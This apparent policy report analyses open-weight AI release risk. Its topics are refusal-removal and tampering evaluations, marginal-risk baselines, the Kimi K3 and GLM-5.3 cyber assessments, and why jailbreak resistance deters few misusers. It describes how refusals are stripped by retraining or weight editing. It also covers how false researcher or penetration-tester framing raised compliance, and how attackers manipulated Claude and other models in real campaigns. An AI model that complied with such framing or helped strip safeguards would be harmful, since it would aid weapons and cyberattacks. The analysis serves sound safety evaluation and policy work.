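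To measure compliance, the researchers generated 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They removed the refusals from models in Meta's Llama-3 family, which ranges from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

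The safety gap widened as the models grew. With their refusals in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. Without refusals, the largest model was much more capable of giving dangerous help than the smallest, but testing only the released models would have made the two look about equally safe. For this reason, Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before training starts, when they can still change the model's size.

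The product is a rough measure. A model that always complied but guessed every answer would still score 0.25. A model may also answer harmless biology questions more accurately than dangerous ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. Two model families are not enough to establish that the gap always grows with size, though it would be surprising if larger models did not usually have more knowledge.

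The result also depends on how refusals are removed. Retraining usually lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while editing the models directly left it almost unchanged. A tester who tried only retraining might conclude that removing refusals damages a model, but an attacker could avoid the damage by editing the model directly. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also warns that the small datasets supplied with the software may not reveal everything a model can do.

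On eight H100s, the toolkit can remove refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, but several current open-weight models are larger. A newer toolkit, *TamperBench* (2026), covers more kinds of attack, including jailbreak-tuning and retraining in several languages, and measures how useful the altered model remains.

### Why a good jailbreak score sets no ceiling

Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. With a modern model's vocabulary, there are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out. The worst answer that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst answer some prompt could produce. Someone who holds the weights has still more options, which gives

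worst result found with prompts ≤ worst result possible with prompts ≤ worst result possible with prompts and modifications

A high jailbreak score raises the first term and the minimum for the other two. If testers can use a jailbreak to get detailed, correct help with a weapon, anyone who downloads the model can get the same help without altering the model. A low score means the first term is low, but it doesn't limit the third, which was very high for gpt-oss on the long-form threat questions.

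Che and colleagues measured how large the difference tends to be. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each. A published TAR model brought the total to 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of modification, and measured how far its score on the WMDP biology questions recovered. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from five of the methods.

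| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Resistance to prompts was evidently a poor guide to resistance to modification, at least among these models. Representation rerouting had the best overall balance of unlearning and usefulness. Prompts raised its score by only two points, so a tester who used only prompts would have thought the model had lost its knowledge of biology. A little retraining restored nearly all of it. RMU was less resistant to prompts but more resistant to modification. TAR resisted modification best, but the model had trouble writing fluent text. The other three methods ended between 64% and 67% under the most effective modification.

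Retraining was also quick. Che and colleagues report that it could reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, though their appendix lists some runs of up to 50. Retraining needed far fewer passes through the model than automated jailbreak searches did. Limited compute is therefore a weak excuse for testing an open-weight model only with prompts, at least when the model is this small.

### What modification tests predict

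Che and colleagues also asked whether modification tests could help developers of hosted models, whose users can send only prompts. If a developer modifies its own model and gets harmful answers, that may be a sign of jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

The researchers compared two kinds of retraining with the five prompt attacks. The better of the two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the researchers could not see. Retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use the results of retraining as a cautious estimate of what unknown jailbreaks might achieve, although the estimate would occasionally be too low.

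Predicting the exact success of prompt attacks was harder. The researchers used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the best prompt attack would do on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include modifications. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%. This improvement is useful but far too small for one kind of test to replace the other.

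There is less evidence on refusals. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine chat models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Retraining again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but the success of modifications did not clearly correlate with the success of prompts. With only nine models, the tests could easily have missed a real correlation. The success of modifications did correlate well with that of one private jailbreaking method, which spreads an attack over several messages.

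All 74 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter original, so larger or differently trained models may behave differently. The predictions also carried over poorly to another set of biology questions from the UK AI Security Institute. A modification test in one subject may therefore poorly predict results in another.

Developers should still include some prompt attacks in a worst-case test. On the original Llama model, a prompt raised the score more than any modification did. Trying jailbreaks first can also save money. If one extracts dangerous help that experts confirm is correct, the developer has enough reason not to release the weights and needn't pay for the retraining.

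### What worst-case tests can miss

A worst-case test also gives only a lower bound on how dangerous an attacker could make the model, because testers can try only some of the possible modifications. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous shows only that those testers couldn't do it with their budget and methods. Tse and colleagues' description of such tests as providing tighter upper bounds is therefore too strong. OpenAI says that its own cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, since better tools or training could raise them.

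The testers' skill therefore matters a lot. OpenAI had an advantage over almost any attacker because it used the methods and staff that had built the model. A small company that retrains its model for an afternoon and finds nothing dangerous has learned much less. It may also have an incentive to stop early, since a dangerous result could prevent the release. As with claims of tamper resistance, developers should report the budget and the attacks tried, along with how fast the model's ability was still rising when the testers stopped.

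Attackers may also find better methods after the release. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that attackers can make an open-weight model more capable of harmful tasks by training it on harmless-looking answers from a stronger hosted model. If so, a model that was safe when published can become more dangerous as other models improve. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI can't recall those copies if its estimate proves too low. To allow for this, a developer should not publish a model that barely passes.

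Testers can also assume too large an attack budget. If they assume seven figures, they may test a model that nobody will build, or one whose makers would keep it to themselves. People freely share models with their refusals removed, but a group that had spent $1 million on a weapons assistant might not share it. Developers can allow for this by reporting one result for the model with only its refusals removed, which almost anyone will soon be able to download, and another for the model after expensive training. If the cheap version is already dangerous, the developer should not publish the weights. If only the expensive version is dangerous, the decision depends on who could afford to make it and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

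## Marginal risk: comparison with what is already available

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A worst-case test can show that an attacker could build something dangerous from a model's weights, but publishing those weights may add little harm if the attacker can already get equally good help elsewhere. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. The reasoning is sound, but the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what the developer chooses to compare the model with.

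### A framework in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. Some of the 25 researchers worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models.

An analyst first defines the threat by specifying who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone hacker and a government's hacking unit need separate analyses. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters and criminal law contain it. After making these estimates, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models, and finally states the assumptions behind the analysis, such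 as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases as they stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had free search tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
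| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, real victims, and models that anyone can tune to depict one person |
| Ease of defence | Fairly good, since the models also help defenders | Poor, since many of the models run on a phone |
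| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They judged the added risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

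The answer for software flaws is now out of date. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could steal a visitor's files and passwords. It compromised six recent Firefox releases. This experiment isn't evidence of criminal use, but the absence of a known case is much less reassuring when an ordinary criminal could afford to try. Browser makers could respond by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, the kind of adaptation the fifth step is meant to catch.

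Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the framework as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing the model or the drawbacks of withholding it, and it can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

### What NTIA did with the idea

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, used marginal risk to advise the president on open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than it would be if the weights were not public, greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. The third condition matters most when a government is considering restrictions on new releases.

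NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and be ready to act when a model crossed one, if necessary by limiting access. It also asked officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can withdraw an ability once a published model has it.

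NTIA recognized a problem with its own advice, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. Worst-case testing before release partly addresses this, as does testing hosted models early to see what open-weight models will probably do next. NTIA also warned against using marginal risk as an excuse to publish an unsafe model just because another already exists.

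### Choosing the baseline

NTIA's three conditions imply that a new model adds risk only if it beats every alternative an attacker has. For the help a model gives, this is roughly

added help = max(0, *N* − max(*W*, *O*, *H*))

where *N* is the help available from the new model once its refusals are gone. *W* is what the attacker can get from web search and ordinary tools, *O* is what the best published open-weight model gives without its refusals, and *H* is what the attacker can get out of the best hosted model despite its safeguards.

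A developer that considers only *W* will find that almost any strong model adds something. One that considers only *O* will usually find a small increase, since new open-weight models tend to be a little better than the last. If it replaces *H* with the full ability of the best hosted model, its model will nearly always look harmless, because open-weight models trail hosted ones. But an attacker can't use that full ability when the hosted model refuses harmful requests and its provider filters requests and bans accounts.

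The jailbreak scores of other companies' hosted models are useful here because they help to estimate *H*. The easier those models are to jailbreak, the more help attackers already have, and the less a new open-weight model adds. The new model's own jailbreak score is not part of the formula, since *N* assumes that someone has removed the model's refusals.

Marginal risk also depends on the attacker's skill. An expert who can already write attacks mainly saves time by using a model, while a novice might gain an ability that web searches would not have given them. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison for each threat it is worried about. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public information did, but models have improved too much since then for a developer to rely on that finding.

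### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The table shows the main results, with the exact exploit scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

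| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for each stage between triggering a known flaw and taking control of the program. Kimi K3 earned its 32.2% without reaching the last stage. The network attack takes place in a simulated company with about 20 computers, and a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

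The press concentrated on the gap with American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave the 32.2% and 76.2% scores directly below the headline. That gap had little bearing on whether Moonshot should publish the weights. To measure the US models' maximum capability, the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. So 76.2% is an upper limit on *H* in this test, and the assessment didn't measure how much of that capability an attacker could get.

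GLM-5.2 was then the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, so the comparison with it was directly relevant. Kimi K3 scored 7.8 points higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the network. The ExploitBench difference is modest and based on only 41 flaws in a single piece of software. The six-step difference is probably larger than it looks because, as TechInformed notes, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

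Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released models had done this, all of them hosted, and the best had succeeded in seven of ten attempts. People who download a model can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 65%. A real company might notice the failures, though UK AISI and CAISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. This was probably the most important result for a decision about the weights.

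Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. That was a good reason for Moonshot to fix the hosted service, but a weaker reason to withhold the weights, because downloaders could alter them anyway.

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights should be measured against the hosted service the developer could have run. Comparing it with the actual service can make publication look safer when that service has weak safeguards, and a developer shouldn't get credit for those. Anyone with an account could already get harmful help from Kimi K3, so publishing the weights would seem to add only privacy and permanence. But before publication, Moonshot could still have added filters or withdrawn the model.

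The assessment came only four days before the deadline. It was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the weights, too late for the results to affect the decision. NTIA had described this problem two years earlier. A developer that wants outside evidence to inform its decision has to give testers the model earlier or be willing to postpone the release.

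### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by matching an open-weight model with a hosted model that scores about as well and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

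The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6. The upper figure comes from the simulated network attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

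Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind hosted models while the difference in ability grows. In April 2026, two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI's July estimate couldn't show whether open-weight models would follow as quickly.

Test results reported in August for GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI (also called Zhipu), suggested that new open-weight models can add to the cyberattack capabilities already available. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular,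 it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with hosted models on an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI and put it six to seven months behind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the gap at about five months, counting from when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but their estimate falls within UK AISI's range. Anyone planning a defence should probably assume that downloadable models will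 match a hosted model's hacking skills about half a year later.

Making hosted models more resistant to jailbreaks might lengthen the delay before open-weight models become dangerous. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the training data would have contained few such answers. This explanation is only a conjecture, and GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap within weeks.

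### Small steps and a rising baseline

Critics of marginal risk object that small increases add up. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores up to 8 percentage points higher on ExploitBench than the best open-weight model so far. Starting from GLM-5.2's 24.4%, the seventh release could pass the 76.2% that the leading US models scored in July. Each developer would have followed the rule, even though it would have barred any of them from releasing that seventh model at the start. However small the permitted increase, the rule doesn't limit the total, because it doesn't limit the number of releases.

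Actual scores rose faster. The best open-weight score went from 24.4% in June to 32.2% in July and 54.4% in August, although the last figure comes from Z.AI, so the testing conditions may have differed. Kimi K3's 7.8-point gain would have narrowly passed the 8-point rule, while GLM-5.3's 22.2-point gain would have failed it by a wide margin.

A fixed ceiling keeps a series of small increases from adding up to a dangerous level. The developer sets a level of dangerous ability, *C*, and publishes a model only if *N* is below *C*, however small the step from the last model. It can still use marginal risk to decide about models below the ceiling. But once another developer has released a model above the ceiling, withholding an equally capable one prevents little harm, because attackers already have one. A ceiling therefore matters most for the first developer to reach it, who also has the most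 to gain commercially from ignoring it.

Even then, two models with the same score may not add the same risk, because the score doesn't account for the cost of running them. In UK AISI's tests, a full-length run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, so it wasn't a substitute for the others. But if a developer released a model as capable as GLM-5.2 that cost as little to run as DeepSeek's, an attacker could make nearly 40 attempts for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

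A related objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Kimi K3 made later models look less exceptional, GLM-5.3 did so again, and a developer could even use its own last model to excuse its next. In principle, a developer should count this effect as part of the harm of a release, but nobody knows how to measure it. It would be more practical to also compare a new model with older ones, such as the best open-weight model from a year earlier. This would make the accumulated change hard to overlook, though it wouldn't settle what to do.

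Baselines that include hosted models rise even when nobody publishes weights. Moonshot's aim of not extending the cyber frontier doesn't limit how capable its open releases can become, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep advancing that frontier. Measuring against that frontier also counts help that hosted models refuse to give as already available to attackers.

Developers sometimes argue that a rival will soon publish an equal model anyway. If they are right, a release brings the harm forward instead of creating it, and the added harm is roughly

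*h* × *m*

where *h* is the extra harm per month while the model is available and *m* is the number of months until the rival's release. This can still be a lot. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI's vetted partners had only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before the company published its weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, but even a short delay is worth something if defenders use it to repair things. The argument also tends to fulfil itself, since the rival may be saying the same.

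### Hosted models that customers can retrain

Some researchers object that restricting weights doesn't solve the problem, because customers can also remove refusals from hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safer, and cite an attack through a retraining service. FAR.AI has since strengthened this argument by quickly removing GPT-4.1's refusals.

If an attacker can do this easily with a strong hosted model, *H* is high and publishing a weaker open-weight model adds little ability. This is a fair objection to treating hosting as automatically safe. NTIA replies that the provider can screen the examples customers send for retraining and mix in others that reinforce refusals, but that neither measure works reliably on downloaded weights.

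In Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious users. The Claude result is more informative than the GLM-5.3 result, because a serious attacker could have removed GLM-5.3's refusals anyway. It suggests that attackers couldn't easily get the same help from a hosted model, so publishing GLM-5.3 added some risk. However, the Claude result covers only simple attacks on one company's models, and that company ran the tests itself.

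If a developer justifies a release by pointing to a rival's badly protected retraining service, it is comparing a permanent source of help with one that might soon disappear. It should set *H* at the level it expects to remain after the rival fixes the obvious flaws.

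## How much jailbreak resistance hinders deliberate misuse

A person who wants harmful help from an AI model will usually get it the easiest way they can. Training a model to resist jailbreaks makes one way harder, so it stops people only when the other ways are hard too.

### Four routes to the same help

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that could give dangerous help. The earlier cost formula covered three ways to get that help: jailbreaking the model as released (*J*), removing its refusals (*R*) and finding a modified copy (*D*). A would-be misuser can also turn to another model that is about as good, at a cost of *A*. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, the price of getting help is then

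cost = min(*J*, *R*, *D*, *A*)

Each cost combines time, money and the risk of getting caught, all expressed in hours of effort. The formula is a simplification for thinking through this question and doesn't come from a published study.

Jailbreak resistance raises only *J*. An invented example shows how much the other three routes matter. Of 1,000 would-be misusers, 600 are willing to spend one hour to get help, 500 are willing to spend two hours, and 50 are willing to spend forty. The developer improves its training until a jailbreak takes forty hours instead of one.

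| Situation | Misusers when a jailbreak takes 1 hour | Misusers when it takes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with no alternative | 600 | 50 |
| Open-weight model, modified copy costs 2 hours | 600 | 500 |
| An equally good model costs 1 hour | 600 | 600 |

On the hosted model, the improvement stops 550 people. If people can get a modified copy with two hours' effort, the improvement stops 100, and the developer could have stopped the same 100 by making jailbreaks take a little over two hours. If they can get an equivalent model with an hour's effort, the improvement stops nobody, whether or not the developer publishes its own model's weights.

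Counting misusers also overstates how much harm jailbreak resistance prevents, because the people it stops are the least determined. Suppose each of the 50 most persistent misusers does 20 times as much harm as each of the others. The 600 misusers then do 1,550 units of harm, and the 50 who remain on the well-protected hosted model still do 1,000. The number of misusers falls by 92%, but the harm falls by only 35%. If a modified copy is available, the harm falls by about 6%.

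### From a score to a cost

A jailbreak score is a percentage, so it has to be converted into effort before it can be used in the formula. If each try takes five minutes and the tries are independent, a jailbreak takes an hour on average when the chance of success is one in 12, and forty hours when it is one in 480. The score would have to fall from about 8% to 0.2% to produce the improvement in the example. A fall from 60% to 30% adds only about eight minutes.

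Jailbreaks also take less effort once people share them. The first person may spend forty hours finding one that works, but everyone after that can paste it in. A provider can block that jailbreak on its own service, but it will keep working on downloaded copies for as long as anyone runs them. A jailbreak can even work on later models than the one it was written for, like the old one that Struppek and colleagues reused on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So *J* for an open-weight model is likely to fall gradually after release, even if nobody ever removes the model's refusals.

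### When resistance still keeps people out

The other routes can be expensive, because the largest open-weight models need hardware that most people don't have. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most deliberate misuse of these models. People without the hardware have to use a copy on a company's servers. If the company runs the model unaltered, the model keeps its trained refusals, and a jailbreak score measured without added filters is a fair guide to the resistance customers will encounter.

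Suppose that in the example, having to run a modified copy raises the time misuse takes from two hours to forty. The number of misusers then falls from 500 to 50, as it does on the hosted model. But this protection is weaker than the price of a month's computing suggests. At the rental prices used earlier, the 18 GPUs for a very large model cost $45 an hour, so a person with one short task might spend $100. Setting up the model across several machines is probably the bigger obstacle, and it disappears when someone else sells access to a modified copy.

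Jailbreak resistance also hinders misuse before a good modified copy exists. If one appears ten days after release, and would-be misusers turn up evenly over a year, the delay reduces the year's total from 500 to about 488. The reduction would be larger if every attempt to remove the model's refusals failed for months, but a developer can't count on this, since people have removed refusals from other large models within days.

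Ignorance of the alternatives probably matters more. The formula assumes that misusers know all four routes, but many won't. Suppose 200 of the 500 people who would spend two hours have never heard of modified copies, and none of them would spend forty hours on a jailbreak. Jailbreak resistance then cuts the number of misusers to 300. This is the strongest reason to care about an open-weight model's jailbreak resistance score, and it depends on misusers being unskilled, in a hurry or not very curious.

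### Who the misusers are

The number of such people depends on the harm. In the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor by what each can do with an open-weight model. The last column below applies the cost formula to each type.

| Type | What they can do | Would more jailbreak resistance stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software and copy published jailbreaks | Sometimes, if they don't find a modified copy |
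| Skilled developers | Edit or retrain a model on a single server | Only if the model is too big for the server |
| Professional teams | Retrain a whole model and build agents around it | Hardly ever |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing power | No |

The types also affect one another, since ordinary users can download a copy that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that a developer who publishes a model exposes it to all four types at once and cannot exclude any of them.

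Four types are still rather coarse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes that evaluators should specify before they test a model: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The tiers for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from less than a day to more than six months. People in the lowest tier of technical skill only write prompts, while those in the second-highest can change a model's weights.

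The attributes can vary separately. In Zhang's example, a small cell of homegrown extremists might have little money or equipment but plenty of expertise and patience. Such a group would find a jailbreak that takes forty hours inconvenient, but might be unable to afford one that needs $14,000 of computing. An angry person who acts alone within a day may not have time to find even a free jailbreak.

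Zhang puts refusal removal in the second-highest tier of technical skill, alongside retraining. That now seems too high for the many models whose refusals a free tool can remove with one command. Running a modified copy at home requires only the second-lowest tier, and using one through a website requires the lowest. A profile of a misuser's own skill can therefore understate what that person can obtain.

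Developers seldom say which of these people they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies that 12 AI developers had published by April 2026. The most specific policy described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack. Other policies used the terms "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor. DeepSeek and MiniMax have more reason to consider this question because they publish their weights, but they had largely said nothing about it in public.

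A jailbreak test also assumes, explicitly or not, a particular kind of misuser. Zhang asks whether five or 100 tries better represent the time and money an actor has. A score based on five tries may be relevant to someone in a hurry, but it is weak evidence about what a patient group with its own copy of the model could do.

### Terrorist misuse

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of its counter-terrorism benchmark, the same test in which two models stripped of their safeguards had helped with nearly every request. The pilot covered almost 2,500 graded answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was sent once, without a jailbreak. About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

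Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. A terrorist could make that false claim in a few seconds, so for many requests *J* was close to zero and the terrorist would have had no reason to look for a modified copy.

Refusal rates also varied by topic. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. In 15% of all answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. The safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's hosted Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so a developer can publish weights without accepting weak refusals.

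These averages probably understate how much help a determined person could get, since that person would choose the most compliant model and try more than once. They also don't measure how often terrorists ask models for help. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical assistance with a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't separate people who jailbroke a chatbot from those who used a modified copy or simply asked and got an answer. It also lags behind events, because prosecutions reveal what people did months or years earlier.

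Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and that AI has so far made them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Tech Against Terrorism replies that a frontier model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware meets the same standard, since it needs no account, leaves no records with a provider and can't be withdrawn. This is convincing for small models but not for the largest ones, at least while the hardware costs more than a house deposit. An ordinary chatbot already on someone's phone meets the sceptics' standard better than a privately run model of either size.

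If lone attackers mostly use whatever chatbot is at hand, refusals matter more against them than against organised groups. But much of the help they get may be non-technical. Over a long conversation, a model can settle someone's doubts, improve a justification for violence or treat the plan as serious. A jailbreak test that grades single answers to technical questions would miss this.

### Routes in real cyberattacks

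The best-documented case of an attacker's choice of model comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It examined the files of an attacker in Zhuhai, China, whose AI agent had accidentally put its entire working directory on the public internet. The attacker used DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them without supervision, and had also set up access to Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models. All five families have open-weight releases, but the attacker used DeepSeek through its developer's own API and didn't need to download a model.

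The attacker had also tried Western tools. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after repeated attempts it had disabled an account it believes was part of the campaign. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. In the cost formula, OpenAI's safeguards raised *J* for its own model, and the attacker switched to another. The attacker had four other model families ready to use, so better safeguards at DeepSeek alone might only have led to one more switch.

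Whether the attacker had to jailbreak DeepSeek is less clear. The agent software included a jailbreaking tool, but the attacker may not have needed it. The attacker also gained little from DeepSeek's compliance. In a session from May 2026, the agent found three systems in China running vulnerable versions of one program but failed to break into any of them, because the attack needed a form that anyone could open without logging in. The attacker carried out the campaign's confirmed break-ins manually, including data theft from three organisations.

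Attackers have also obtained substantial help from a well-protected hosted model. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a group that manipulated Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying operation. People did the rest, mostly starting the campaign and approving important steps. The group couldn't alter Claude's weights, so it relied on jailbreaking. Its requests left a record, and Anthropic could use their pace and volume to estimate how much of the work was done by people and how much by Claude.

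The largest recent wave of attacks involves ARTEX, free software that directs AI agents through penetration tests, which are break-ins that a system's owner has authorised. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August. In South Korea, they took about 67,000 people's personal data from financial institutions. Another attack on a cloud backup service made more than 2,250 of its customers' systems accessible to the attackers.

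Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Getting past the safeguards therefore took these attackers about as much effort as falsely claiming to be a researcher took in the terrorism pilot. A model with a higher score on openly malicious requests wouldn't have hindered them much more, because their instructions looked like those of a legitimate security tester.

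*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used mid-tier open-weight models and familiar techniques, without exploiting any previously unknown software flaws. When a mid-tier model is good enough, an attacker has many substitutes, and *A* is low. Jailbreak resistance is more useful on a model that can do something no other model can, provided that the developer keeps it hosted. If the developer releases the weights, people will soon have modified copies with the same ability.

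Attackers in Britain use a similar mixture of routes. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking frameworks, which people combine with either cheap open models or API access from illegal resellers. A reseller's customers are harder to ban because the provider sees only the reseller's account. But the hosted model still refuses some of their requests, so jailbreak resistance still matters on that route.

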